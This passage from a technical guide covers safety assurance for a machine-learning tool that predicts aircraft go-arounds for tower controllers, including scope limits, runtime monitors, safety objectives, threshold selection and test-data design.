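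Some unfamiliar situations do not show up in the recorded inputs. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter that would have excluded them. For example, an airline might tell its crews to break off an unstable approach at 1,000 feet instead of 500. The positions, speeds and winds would look the same as before, but more of those approaches would end in a go-around. No check on the existing inputs can detect this change, so the provider has to find it by keeping in contact with airlines and monitoring the tool in service.

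### Enforcing the limits in the tower

A limit has an effect only if software or staff can tell when the operation crosses it. For the go-around tool, conventional code can do most of this checking. It checks whether each feed is present and recent enough, and whether it has frozen, since an aircraft on approach cannot report the same position twice. It then compares the inputs with the permitted ranges and with rules such as the one for tailwinds and gaps.

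A detector of unfamiliar data can look for what these rules miss. It compares the combination of an arrival's inputs with the training data and flags an arrival that resembles none of the examples. EASA also asks for an indication of confidence in the model's output, and for the system to monitor that confidence and make the results available for recording. The input checks are still needed, because a model can give a confident score to an approach unlike anything in its training data. The provider also has to look over weeks or months for drift in how often particular values occur, because it will not show in a single arrival.

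When a check fails, the display should show "not available" for every arrival the failure affects. A missing position for one aircraft affects that arrival and perhaps the one behind it, while a failed wind sensor affects all arrivals. The message must look different from the normal display when there is no alert. It should stay on until the data have been good for a set time, say two minutes, because a display that flickers between working and not working would be worse than one that stays off.

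The Eurocontrol spacing tool can fall back on its cautious calculation. The go-around tool has no older calculation behind it, so the fallback is the controller, working as before the tool arrived. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The controller handles the affected arrival without the tool, watching the approach and releasing a departure only if there would be enough room after a go-around.
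2. If an alert was showing when the tool dropped out, the departure stays at its holding point until the controller has checked the approach by radar or through the window. The loss of the tool does not cancel the alert.
3. If all arrivals are affected, the controller tells the supervisor, who informs the other controllers, calls technical staff and logs the time.
4. When the display recovers, the supervisor announces that the tool is back in use. Controllers wait for the next arrival before using it.

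This procedure is safe only if the tower could handle the same traffic without the tool. If managers have used the alerts to justify more departures per hour, going back to the old way of working leaves controllers with more traffic than they ever handled that way. EASA asks developers to include such degraded conditions in their operational scenarios, and the provider can rehearse them in the simulator by switching off the tool during a busy period.

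### Whether the detector needs assurance too

One objection is that a detector of unfamiliar data is often a learned model itself, with its own training data and blind spots. If the go-around model needs a check because nobody can establish its safety by reading its code, then so does the detector, and adding a third model to check the detector would only repeat the problem.

EASA's current position strengthens this objection. Such detectors often learn from unlabelled data, because nobody has a complete collection of unfamiliar approaches to label. EASA considers the methods for assuring this kind of learning less mature, and expects at first to accept it only at the lowest software assurance level. It will accept models trained on labelled examples, such as the go-around model, one level higher. A provider may therefore be unable to claim more assurance for a learned detector than for the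 model it checks.

One reply is to make the check simpler than the thing it checks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines a long-established aircraft design in which a monitor watches a complex function and marks its output as invalid when necessary. Developers can assign the strictest assurance level, A, to a monitor built from simple, easily verified technology, and a less demanding level, such as C, to the complex function. For the go-around tool, the monitor would be the conventional code that checks feed age, ranges and known combinations. Engineers can read and test that code in full.

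Fenn and colleagues also point out that this arrangement has a weakness when the complex function uses machine learning. Simple range checks may not show whether an output is safe, and a more capable monitor is harder to verify. Coverage functions ease this problem because the difficult statistical work takes place before the tool enters service, and the software then only has to look up whether a group is covered. But they protect only against the gaps that the developers thought to look for.

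A provider that keeps the learned detector as an extra precaution still has to test it together with the model, even if the safety case does not rely on it, because the detector can block correct alerts. Go-arounds often follow unusual approaches, which the detector flags. Suppose it blocks the tool's output for 1 per cent of normal landings and 20 per cent of go-arounds. The controller would see "not available" about 1,000 times a year for landings that end normally, twice as often as the tool now raises an alert. If the blocked go-arounds include 20 per cent of those that the tool would have predicted, correct alerts fall from 200 to 160, and recall drops from 67 to 53 per cent.

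The monitor design also assumes that losing the function is less serious than getting a wrong output from it. That holds for the go-around tool as long as the fallback procedure works. The provider can then base its argument on simple checks for the known limits and on attentive controllers for the rest, with a learned detector as an optional addition. If the tower could no longer manage safely without the tool, "not available" would itself be a hazard that no detector could remove.

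### A scope statement for the go-around tool

The airport and the values below are invented. The airport has a single runway, which aircraft use in both directions. The excluded conditions are rare enough that the yearly totals remain about 100,000 arrivals and 300 go-arounds.

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Alert the tower controller when an arriving aircraft is likely to go around |
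| Users | Tower controllers qualified at this airport who have completed the training for the tool; supervisors with the same training may view the alerts |
| Decision it may inform | Whether to keep the next departure at its holding point |
| Site and runway | This airport's runway, for landings in either direction |
| Traffic | Aeroplanes on straight-in instrument approaches, at up to 28 arrivals an hour and with gaps of 3 to 15 nautical miles |
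| Weather | Headwind of up to 35 knots or tailwind of up to 10 knots; visibility of at least 550 metres |
| Linked limit | Gap of at least 4 nautical miles when the tailwind exceeds 5 knots |
| Lead time | Alert at 4 nautical miles from the runway, about 77 seconds before a go-around that begins at 1 mile at 140 knots |
| Data feeds and maximum age | Radar positions of the arrival and the aircraft ahead, 8 seconds; runway wind, 60 seconds; visibility, 60 seconds |
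| Other systems | Radar processing, weather sensors, arrival sequencing program, tower display |
| Outside these limits | The display shows "not available" and the controller follows the fallback procedure |
| Tasks that stay with the controller | Watching every arrival for a go-around, with or without an alert |

The provider excludes the following uses and conditions:

| Exclusion | Reason | Enforcement |
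|---|---|---|
| Treating the absence of an alert as a reason to release a departure | 100 of the 300 go-arounds a year come without an alert | Procedure and training |
| Stopping an aircraft that has begun its take-off roll because of an alert | Stopping at high speed carries its own risks, and 300 of the 500 alerts a year are false | Procedure and training |
| Using alerts or scores to tighten the spacing between arrivals | This is a separate decision with its own hazards, and smaller gaps would take the model outside its training data | Procedure; supervisors see alerts but no scores |
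| Training flights that plan to go around | The crew's intention is not among the model's inputs | The controller marks the flight, and the display shows "not available" |
| Tailwind above 5 knots with a gap under 4 nautical miles | The training data contain no such approach | Software check |
| Visibility below 550 metres | The tower uses different spacing in these conditions, and the training data contain too few examples | Software check |
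| Use at any other airport | The developers fitted the model to this airport's approaches and procedures | Contract and software licence |

Software can enforce the wind and visibility limits on every arrival, but it cannot detect the first excluded use, in which a controller releases a departure because no alert has appeared. The recording would look the same if the controller had looked at the approach and judged the gap to be safe. The provider therefore needs evidence from simulator sessions and conversations with controllers that they have not come to rely on the absence of an alert.

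## Setting alert targets and thresholds from the safety assessment

Once a scope statement has defined what the tool is for, the provider sets safety objectives to limit how often it may be wrong. A safety objective is the highest acceptable frequency of a hazardous failure, and it is stricter when the effects are more severe. The provider works backwards from the effects of a failure to the error rate the model is allowed, then chooses the alert threshold. A provider that starts with the threshold may be unable to tell whether even good test results are good enough.

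### How an alert can fail

Alerts can be missed, false, late or misleading, and the tool can also stop working without anyone noticing. For the go-around tool, the provider could trace these failures as follows (the frequencies are invented):

| Failure | Effect in the tower | Possible safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: a go-around begins without an alert | A controller who has come to expect alerts notices late, and a departure climbs out close to the other aircraft | Controllers respond late no more often than before the tool arrived |
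| False: the aircraft lands after an alert | A departure waits a minute or two longer | None while the controller only holds the departure; the tower sets a limit on delay instead |
| Late: the alert appears when the departure is already rolling | The controller may try to stop an aircraft at high speed | Less than once in 100 years |
| Misleading: the alert gives the controller a wrong picture | The controller lets another aircraft cross the runway, expecting a go-around, and the approaching aircraft lands | Less than once in 100 years |
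| Lost without notice: the tool stops but the display looks normal | Controllers take the absence of alerts as a sign of normal landings | Less than once in 10 years for longer than a minute |

A missed alert and the loss of the tool need separate rows because the tool can miss a go-around while all its parts are working. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) corrects an earlier safety assessment of a cockpit alert that had treated the two as the same failure. Input checks can detect a frozen feed, but they cannot detect that the model has given a low score to an approach that will end in a go-around.

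SafeOPS, the European project on go-around prediction, traced the effects of its predictions more formally. *Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) starts from Eurocontrol's Accident-Incident Model, a set of fault trees for different types of accident. Each tree shows the barriers that keep a normal situation from becoming an accident, such as the controller's management of the runway, and the errors and faults that could defeat each barrier. Where two things must both go wrong, the model multiplies their probabilities. For example, a wrong clearance puts an aircraft on an occupied runway only if the controller issues it and the pilot follows it without noticing. Where either fault alone would defeat the barrier, the model multiplies the probabilities that each is absent to get the probability that the barrier holds.

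Abate and Humm looked for where a prediction would change these trees. They covered runway collisions, mid-air collisions, wake turbulence and flight into terrain, and drew a new tree for aircraft that run off the runway after a stopped take-off. They added a misleading prediction to the runway tree as another source of bad information, and a controller's resulting misjudgement as another human error. Elsewhere, they found that predictions would mainly give controllers more time to plan.

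The controllers who were consulted thought the runway-crossing error very unlikely, because they are trained not to base a clearance on an assumption. Two controllers who filled in a questionnaire rated the likelihood of being misled at 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale. Neither had used the tool, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would behave after a year of mostly correct alerts.

The controllers also rejected stopping a rolling departure because of a prediction. However, cancelling a take-off clearance had come up as an option in the project's earlier workshops (Humm and Abate, 2022, *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*). The provider at the invented airport therefore has good reason to keep its explicit ban on doing so.

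### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai shows how to turn an objective into a requirement on a model, using the example of a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi into a restricted part of an airport. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network searches the images for "no entry" signs. Pilots still rely mainly on their own lookout, and the alert helps if they are distracted, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor.

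Aviation standards do not normally give software a failure probability. They require a more rigorous development process as the consequences of an error become more serious. Pai argues that a machine-learning model also needs a number, because even a model that runs exactly as built will give wrong answers for some share of its inputs. The derivation has four steps:

1. The objective for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one in 1,000 hours.
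2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the possible causes. Missed detections by the model receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Over the average flight of four hours, the full objective would allow 4 × 10⁻³, so missed detections get a tenth of it.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per flight, but dividing by the number of signs makes it in effect a limit for each sign.
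4. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

The last step links the objective to the network's performance on a single image. If the network misses a share *p* of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

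P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images the network misses. The formula gives these results:

| Images missed | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Far below |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | At the limit |
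| 15% | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | More than three times |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ | About twenty times |

Pai sets the maximum miss rate on single images at 10 per cent, which leaves a margin below 12.4 per cent and requires a recall of at least 90 per cent. This modest recall is enough to meet the strict limit on missed signs because the network gets 12 chances to detect each sign. Testers must also measure the miss rate precisely enough to know that it lies within the margin. Using a cautious statistical bound, Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to measure it to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

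The calculation leaves out false detections. Confirming a sign after five detections instead of six would allow the network to miss the sign in more images, but fewer mistaken detections would also be enough to trigger a false alert. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

### When errors come together

The 12 images show the same sign moments apart, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera at one sign in 100, and that the network then misses the sign in 90 per cent of images. At the other 99 signs, it misses the sign in about 9.2 per cent of images. The overall miss rate per image is still 10 per cent, as Pai requires. But the system misses nearly every sign in low sun, and therefore about 1 per cent of all signs, which is 50 times the limit. In the extreme case, where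 the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, the repeated images provide no protection and the system misses 10 per cent of signs.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence only helps to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished component on realistic sequences of images. This argument works for the limit on missed signs, which means the same thing whether or not errors are linked, but not for the limit on missed images, because a network can meet that limit and still miss far too many signs. An assurance case should therefore rest on counts of whole encounters with a sign. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses the sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, testers would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

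The go-around tool could have the same problem. Its developers might have it confirm a prediction over several radar updates, then multiply the error rates as if the updates were independent. But an approach that looks normal at one update will usually look normal four seconds later. If the crew later breaks off the landing because of a vehicle on the runway, the tool will have missed the go-around at every update for the same reason.

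The Accident-Incident Model also treats contributing factors at the same level as independent. A fault tree that multiplies the tool's miss rate by the controller's underestimates the chance that both miss a go-around if they tend to miss the same ones, such as a sudden go-around just above the runway.

### What SafeOPS achieved

Hernández, Beller and colleagues (*Complete data pipeline description and ML solution*, 2022) trained SafeOPS's models on weather reports and on the positions that aircraft broadcast around Frankfurt and Munich between 2018 and 2020. The data covered 370,855 approaches with 1,318 go-arounds at Frankfurt, and 219,488 approaches with 773 go-arounds at Munich. That is about 35 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches at each airport.

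The models made each prediction when the aircraft was 4 nautical miles from the runway. Controllers preferred this point because a prediction at 2 miles would leave too little time to react. About 98 per cent of go-arounds began within the last 2 miles, so a prediction at 4 miles comes before nearly all of them.

Hernández and colleagues compared nine models. One of the simplest caught 29 per cent of Munich's go-arounds, but only 6 per cent of its alerts were correct. They chose gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Humm and Abate converted the final results into counts per 10,000 approaches:

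| | Frankfurt | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 91% |
| Recall | 43% | 21% |
| Correct alerts | 14–15 | 7–8 |
| False alerts | 2 | 1 |
| Missed go-arounds | 20–21 | 27–28 |

The recall is low partly because the data don't cover everything that causes a go-around. Controllers order some go-arounds, for example when another aircraft is slow to leave the runway, and the approaching aircraft's flight path shows no sign of this beforehand. A better model trained on the same data would still miss most of these go-arounds.

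The precision figures are uncertain. Munich's percentages match a test with 41 correct alerts and 4 false ones, and with so few alerts the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 98 per cent. Frankfurt's higher recall also needs checking. One of its runways accounts for 1 per cent of the approaches but 12 per cent of the go-arounds, and Hernández and colleagues suspect that their software assigned some aircraft to the wrong one of three parallel runways. An aircraft with the wrong runway label would appear far off course, and distance from the runway centreline was among the strongest predictors at Frankfurt. Some of the model's success there may therefore come from detecting labelling errors, which would not help in a live tower.

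### Why controllers accepted so many misses

The SafeOPS team could have lowered the threshold to catch more go-arounds, but chose high precision because controllers in a series of workshops wanted to be able to treat an alert as almost certain. Controllers found percentages hard to interpret in the few seconds they had, and some feared that a number beside an aircraft's call sign would be mistaken for part of it. If the tool were to show lower probabilities, controllers wanted clear instructions on what to do at each level.

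Controllers told Humm and Abate that they would be likely to hold a departure if a go-around were predicted, even at a probability of 50 per cent or less, because safety comes before capacity. With a less precise tool, they would therefore hold many departures for aircraft that then land. Some controllers said that false alerts were not a real problem, because go-arounds always come as a surprise today.

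Experience with older warning systems supports the majority. Humm and Abate describe an airspace warning that once alerted controllers to aircraft they were not handling and to aircraft that would cross only a corner of a restricted area. A threshold on the model's score does little to prevent such nuisance alerts. The go-around tool can avoid one kind by alerting only when a departure is waiting, provided it has reliable data on departures.

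CORDIS's *From Prediction to Decision Support*, the project's summary for the European Commission, concludes that predictions would make complex go-arounds safer and that false predictions would reduce capacity negligibly. This conclusion, which draws partly on a simple simulation with controllers, applies to a tool that raises one or two false alerts per 10,000 approaches. It would not hold at a much lower threshold.

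### The arithmetic of rare events

The go-around example has so far used a setting with 40 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall to explain the terms. The middle column below shows a year at the invented airport with a setting like the one SafeOPS reached at Munich. The last column shows a setting that may sound better, because it catches 60 per cent of go-arounds and raises a false alert on only 1 per cent of normal landings.

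| | High precision | High recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 60% |
| False alerts, as a share of normal landings | 0.007% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 60 | 180 |
| False alerts | About 7 | 997 |
| Missed go-arounds | 240 | 120 |
| Precision | 90% | 15% |

At the high-precision setting, the tower receives an alert every five or six days, and nine out of ten are correct. At the high-recall setting, it receives more than three a day, but about 85 per cent are false because there are 332 normal landings for every go-around. To keep 90 per cent precision while catching 60 per cent of go-arounds, the tool could raise only 20 false alerts a year, or one for every 5,000 normal landings.

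Some common measures hide this problem. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen go-around gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal landing. Hernández and colleagues report about 0.9 for both airports, although the Frankfurt model caught twice the share of go-arounds that the Munich model did. A supplier who quotes only an ROC figure has therefore not shown that its alerts are usable. Hernández and colleagues recommend the precision-recall curve instead. The area under it was 0.53 for Frankfurt and 0.35 for Munich, which they compare with 0.01 for random guessing. The correct baseline is the share of approaches that end in a go-around, about 0.0035, so their models beat chance by more than they claimed.

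The provider can now check its objective for missed alerts, which is that controllers respond late no more often than before. Suppose that in 100 of the 300 go-arounds each year, a departure will have just taken off unless an alert has led the controller to hold it. Suppose also that controllers without the tool respond late in 1 per cent of these cases, or once a year. With 20 per cent recall, the tool misses 80 of the 100. If controllers stay as watchful as before and handle every predicted go-around in time, late responses fall to 0.8 a year. But if they start to rely on the tool and respond late in 1.25 per cent of the missed cases, late responses return to one a year.

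At 60 per cent recall, 40 of 100 go-arounds come without an alert, and the tower would be worse off only if controllers responded late in more than 2.5 per cent of those 40. Higher recall raises the rate of late responses the tower can tolerate, but it probably also makes controllers more complacent. Abate and Humm warn that if the tool predicted more go-arounds, controllers might begin to read the absence of an alert as confirmation of a landing. The high-precision setting misses four go-arounds out of five, so it gives controllers little reason to do this. That is an advantage, but only evidence from controllers at work can show how large it is.

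If the provider chooses that setting, it must also correct the number of go-arounds a year without an alert in its scope statement from 100 to 240.

### Choosing a threshold and defending the choice

Once a provider knows how many errors of each kind it can accept, it still has to find a threshold score that keeps errors within those limits and explain to its regulator why it chose that score.

**Calibration.** A model is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. To check this, developers group past approaches by score and compare each group's average score with the share that ended in a go-around. Training methods for rare events can upset calibration. Hernández and colleagues, for example, added artificial go-arounds to their training data until there were about 5 for every 100 normal landings, roughly 14 times the real proportion. If the artificial examples resembled real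 ones, a raw score of 0.5 from this model would correspond to a probability of about 7 per cent. Developers can correct this after training by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies.

Rodrigues and Creen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, applied this correction to models that forecast incidents from factors such as workload and weather. It cut the models' Brier scores by about 10 per cent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A low score can be misleading when events are rare. A go-around tool that gave every arrival the same probability of 0.3 per cent would score about 0.003, close to a perfect zero, but would be useless.

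Precision also differs from the threshold, even in a calibrated model. A threshold of 0.9 means that each alert has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. The threshold can be lower if the target is an average precision of 90 per cent, because alerts with scores above 0.9 offset those with scores below it.

**Decision-curve analysis.** This method weighs false alerts against correct ones. The provider first decides the lowest probability of a go-around, *t*, at which it would want an alert. This choice implies an exchange rate, because someone who wants an alert at 10 per cent accepts nine false alerts for one correct one. The net benefit of a setting is then:

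Net benefit = correct alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)

Analysts usually divide the result by the number of cases. For the two settings of the go-around tool, counted over a year, it gives:

| Lowest probability worth an alert | False alerts accepted per correct one | Net benefit, high precision | Net benefit, high recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 60 | 128 |
| 10% | 9 | 59 | 69 |
| 20% | 4 | 58 | −69 |
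| 50% | 1 | 53 | −817 |

The high-recall setting is better if the tower would accept more than about eight false alerts for each correct one, but worse than having no tool if the tower would accept fewer than about five and a half. SafeOPS's controllers wanted near certainty, so they would clearly accept few false alerts.

Rodrigues and Creen report that their model's net benefit peaked at about 0.015, near a threshold of 0.07. They interpret this as preventing 10 to 15 accidents per 1,000 controller sessions that would otherwise have gone unpredicted. This overstates the result, because net benefit counts correct alerts minus a penalty for false ones, and an alert prevents an accident only if someone acts on it in time. Their data were also synthetic. A provider should not adopt a threshold just because the curve peaks there. The right threshold depends on how the tower weighs missed accidents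 against false alerts, and managers and controllers have to settle that before anyone draws the curve.

The formula also gives every correct alert the same value. If only a third of correct alerts occur while a departure is waiting, the other two-thirds are nuisance alerts, and the provider should exclude them when calculating the benefit.

A conformal threshold puts a statistical limit on the share of events the tool misses. Suppose the provider wants to catch at least 60 per cent of go-arounds. It takes 300 past go-arounds that the developers did not use for training and ranks their scores from highest to lowest. It then multiplies 301 by 0.6, rounds up to 181, and sets the threshold at the 181st score. If the next go-around is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has at least a 60 per cent chance of reaching the threshold.

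In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this idea to test flights, in which pilots perform risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is not fully known. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares this prediction with safe and unsafe simulated flights. They built the monitor ten times, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 others. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed within the chosen limit. The tests were simulations of a single manoeuvre, and a quarter of a second is hardly enough for a pilot to react. But their definition of a miss is worth copying because it includes alerts that come too late.

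The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that future events resemble past ones closely enough that their order would not matter. If an airline changes its rules for unstable approaches, the old ranking no longer applies. The limit is also an average over all go-arounds, so the tool could catch nearly all of them in strong winds and almost none in calm weather. The limit does not cover false alerts, so a provider could guarantee 60 per cent recall and still get the 997 false alerts of the high-recall setting.

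These methods serve different purposes, and a provider could use them in sequence. It would calibrate the scores, agree with the controllers on an exchange rate, set the threshold accordingly, and use the conformal calculation to state how many go-arounds the tool is expected to catch. It would then record the threshold in the configuration baseline, so that any later change requires reopening the assurance argument.

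### Detecting go-arounds instead of predicting them

At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, by contrast, the Go-Around Detection System (GARDS) alerts controllers once a go-around has begun. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Dutch air navigation service provider, LVNL, developed it because controllers do not always learn of a go-around at once. Pilots have to fly the aircraft before they report, and a controller who believes an aircraft has landed may already be looking at another runway. Schiphol often uses runways whose traffic can conflict, so a late response there could lead to a serious incident.

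GARDS compares each aircraft's position with a "tunnel" around the normal approach path, starting 4.5 nautical miles from the runway. It also checks the aircraft's speed over the runway, because an aircraft that is going around doesn't slow down as a landing aircraft would, and this is noticeable before the climb. When it detects a go-around, it announces the runway's name twice and puts an orange square around the aircraft on the ground display. Controllers can easily understand why an alert appeared, which is much harder with a score from hundreds of decision trees.

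LVNL adjusted the tunnels to each runway's flight patterns to give early alerts without too many false ones. It used more than five years of radar data, with over 1 million arrivals and 2,000 go-arounds. The Foundation's article gives no rates for missed or false alerts, so it cannot be used to compare LVNL's alerts with SafeOPS on precision or recall.

The large advantage of detection is that the go-around has already started, so its cause does not matter. The system can also catch go-arounds that controllers order or that follow a sudden problem on the runway. The disadvantage is that controllers get less lead time, and the departure may already be in the air when GARDS raises the alert. According to the article, controllers often notice a go-around before GARDS does. LVNL therefore treats GARDS as a safety net behind the controller's normal work, which lowers the risk that controllers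 come to depend on it.

The invented airport could use both prediction and detection. Prediction would give early warning of 60 go-arounds a year, and detection would be a backup for the 240 that are not predicted. But LVNL found that detection needs position updates every second and that updates every four seconds would be too slow. The invented airport accepts radar positions up to eight seconds old, so it would need better surveillance first. If both systems then used the same data feed, a freeze in that feed could stop both from alerting, and the provider would have to set a separate objective for that failure.

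## Testing the model before it goes into service

A threshold that works on past approaches will work in service only if future approaches produce similar scores. The developers and the provider test this before the tool goes live. The order of the tests matters because an error in the data undermines every later result.

### What learning assurance adds to software assurance

Conventional software assurance follows a V-shaped process. Engineers break requirements down into design and code, then test from individual pieces of code up to the assembled system. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies on tracing requirements to code. But no line of code in the go-around model corresponds to "recognise an approach that is too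 fast". Even if the program that runs the model has no bugs, the model can still repeat a mistake it learned from mislabelled training data.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required. EASA draws the process as a W. In the first half, developers set requirements for the data and the model, prepare the data, train the model and test it. In the second half, they convert the model into the software that will run in service, test it again and check that the data and tests were adequate. Developers still use the V-shaped process alongside it for the display, the data feeds and other conventional parts.

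Sridhar and colleagues propose a lighter process for airborne software whose failure would have only minor effects. It combines automated tests and manual reviews into a score out of 100, with 80 or more counting as strong assurance. They tried the process on a system that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft and found that image noise worsened its performance. Because good paperwork can offset a failed robustness test in a weighted total, an assurance case needs the separate test and review results.

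### Where the data and labels come from

EASA expects developers to trace every data set to its source and make each processing step reproducible. For the go-around tool, a reviewer should be able to pick any landing approach in the training data and find its original radar recording, wind reading and tower log entry.

Cleaning the data can introduce errors, and EASA's list of possible errors includes those made when people or tools remove presumed outliers. An approach that is far too high may look like a radar fault, but it is also the kind that ends in a go-around. Filling gaps in a radar track with average values can make an unusual approach look normal.

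The SafeOPS team wrote an algorithm to label each flight as a landing or a go-around. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes two checks on it. The team inspected samples of the labelled go-arounds for mislabelled landings. It also compared the number of labelled go-arounds in certain months with the air navigation service provider's own figures, because there were hundreds of thousands of landings, too many to search by eye for missed go-arounds.

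Monthly totals can still hide errors that cancel out. If the algorithm misses four of a month's 25 go-arounds and labels four landings as go-arounds, the total is still 25. The invented tower can avoid this by checking each labelled go-around against its log. Beller and colleagues consider formal data quality requirements the most important task that SafeOPS left open, because without them outsiders cannot judge developers' claims about a model.

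### Keeping the test data separate

Developers fit the model to a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and use a test set only at the end. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. It also warns that developers may need a new test set if they change the model because of poor test results. At the invented airport, collecting another 300 go-arounds for it would take a year.

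Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training and makes the results look too good. Suppose the developers take ten radar updates from each approach and randomly assign 80 per cent of the updates to training and the rest to testing. Although no update is in both sets, almost every approach in the test set also has updates in the training set, so the model can score well by matching an approach it has already learned. All data from one flight must therefore go into the same set.

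Splitting by flight is not enough if go-arounds come in clusters. One gusty afternoon may produce six, and a random split would put some in training and some in testing. Splitting by time keeps them together and resembles real use, in which a model trained on the past has to predict the future. With four years of recordings, the developers could train on the first two years (about 600 go-arounds), holding out whole weeks to compare versions of the model. They could then set the alert threshold on the third year and test on the fourth.

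Leakage can also come from data preparation. Developers who create artificial go-arounds by blending real ones must do so after the split, using only training data. They also have to check when each input became available. If the archive contains a landing sequence that controllers revised because of a go-around, the model's recall will be excellent on the archive but much lower in the tower.

### Whether the data cover the declared scope

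One method in EASA's concept paper divides the range of each input into bands and counts the data points in every combination of bands. EASA also asks developers to evaluate the model across all pairs of parameters in the ODD. Six inputs with five bands each form 15 pairs, which give 375 pairwise combinations of bands, compared with 15,625 combinations for all six inputs together. Each pairwise combination has an average of 12 of the 300 test go-arounds. This check would find the missing combination of tailwind and short gap, but it could miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

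EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for this and other parts of learning assurance. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* (May 2024). The researchers worked on three applications: transcribing controllers' radio instructions, finding damage in images of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

Researchers studied whether data are complete, meaning they include all the relevant conditions, and representative, meaning the conditions occur in realistic proportions. They identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, but no method they tested could isolate even some of them. The methods gave useful but imprecise information that experts had to interpret, and none was sufficient alone. For the go-around tool, controllers and pilots would have to judge whether a combination of conditions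 with no data is impossible in practice, rare, or missing from the recordings by accident.

### What 300 go-arounds can show

Suppose a larger airport tests its model on 300 go-arounds from four runways in three classes of weather. The 12 groups contain 25 go-arounds each on average. If the model predicts 5 of the 25 in one group, its measured recall is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 41 per cent. This is the range of true values that are reasonably consistent with the result. The interval narrows slowly as the group grows:

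| Go-arounds in the group | Interval if the model predicts 20% | Interval if the model predicts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7–41% | 39–79% |
| 50 | 10–34% | 45–74% |
| 300 | 16–25% | 54–66% |

The invented airport has one runway with two landing directions, so the same three weather classes would give six groups of about 50 go-arounds each. To measure a recall of 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points in each of the larger airport's 12 groups, testers would need about 250 go-arounds per group, or 3,000 in total. Collecting that many at 300 a year would take ten years, and by then the oldest data may no longer describe the airport's traffic.

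It is tempting to report only the overall figure because its interval is narrow. These invented results for the larger airport show the danger:

| Runway | Go-arounds | Predicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| B | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| C | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The model meets a target of 20 per cent recall overall but gives no warning of any of the 20 go-arounds on runway D. If its true recall there were 20 per cent, it would miss 20 in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, so the developers should look for a cause, such as a wrongly surveyed approach path. Galibert and colleagues similarly point out that, for a model with 95 per cent accuracy, it matters how the errors are distributed.

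Some poor results will be due to chance. If true recall is 20 per cent in all 12 groups, there is still a 28 per cent chance that, in at least one group, the model predicts no more than one of the 25 go-arounds. The provider should therefore define the groups before seeing the results, and investigate a weak group before blaming the model. If a group remains too small to assess, the provider can collect more data, justify combining it with a similar group, or exclude it from the tool's scope.

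### Eurocontrol's framework for even error rates

In 2022, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, proposed a way to prevent averages from hiding failures. They worked at Eurocontrol and two Belgian-based companies, Euranova and Wake Prediction Technologies (WaPT). In their definition, a safety-critical application must keep to a set error rate across different combinations of conditions as well as overall. The framework has five parts:

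1. **Predictive strategy.** One model predicts the expected value, such as the time an aircraft needs to reach the runway. A second adds a safety margin, called a buffer. If the provider accepts errors in 2 per cent of cases, the developers set the buffer to be large enough in the other 98 per cent.
2. **Coverage functions.** Independent data show for which groups the predictions stay within the accepted error rate.
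3. **Conservative strategy.** A simpler and more cautious calculation is available for all other cases.
4. **Strategy selector.** A decision tree uses the coverage results to choose between the two calculations.
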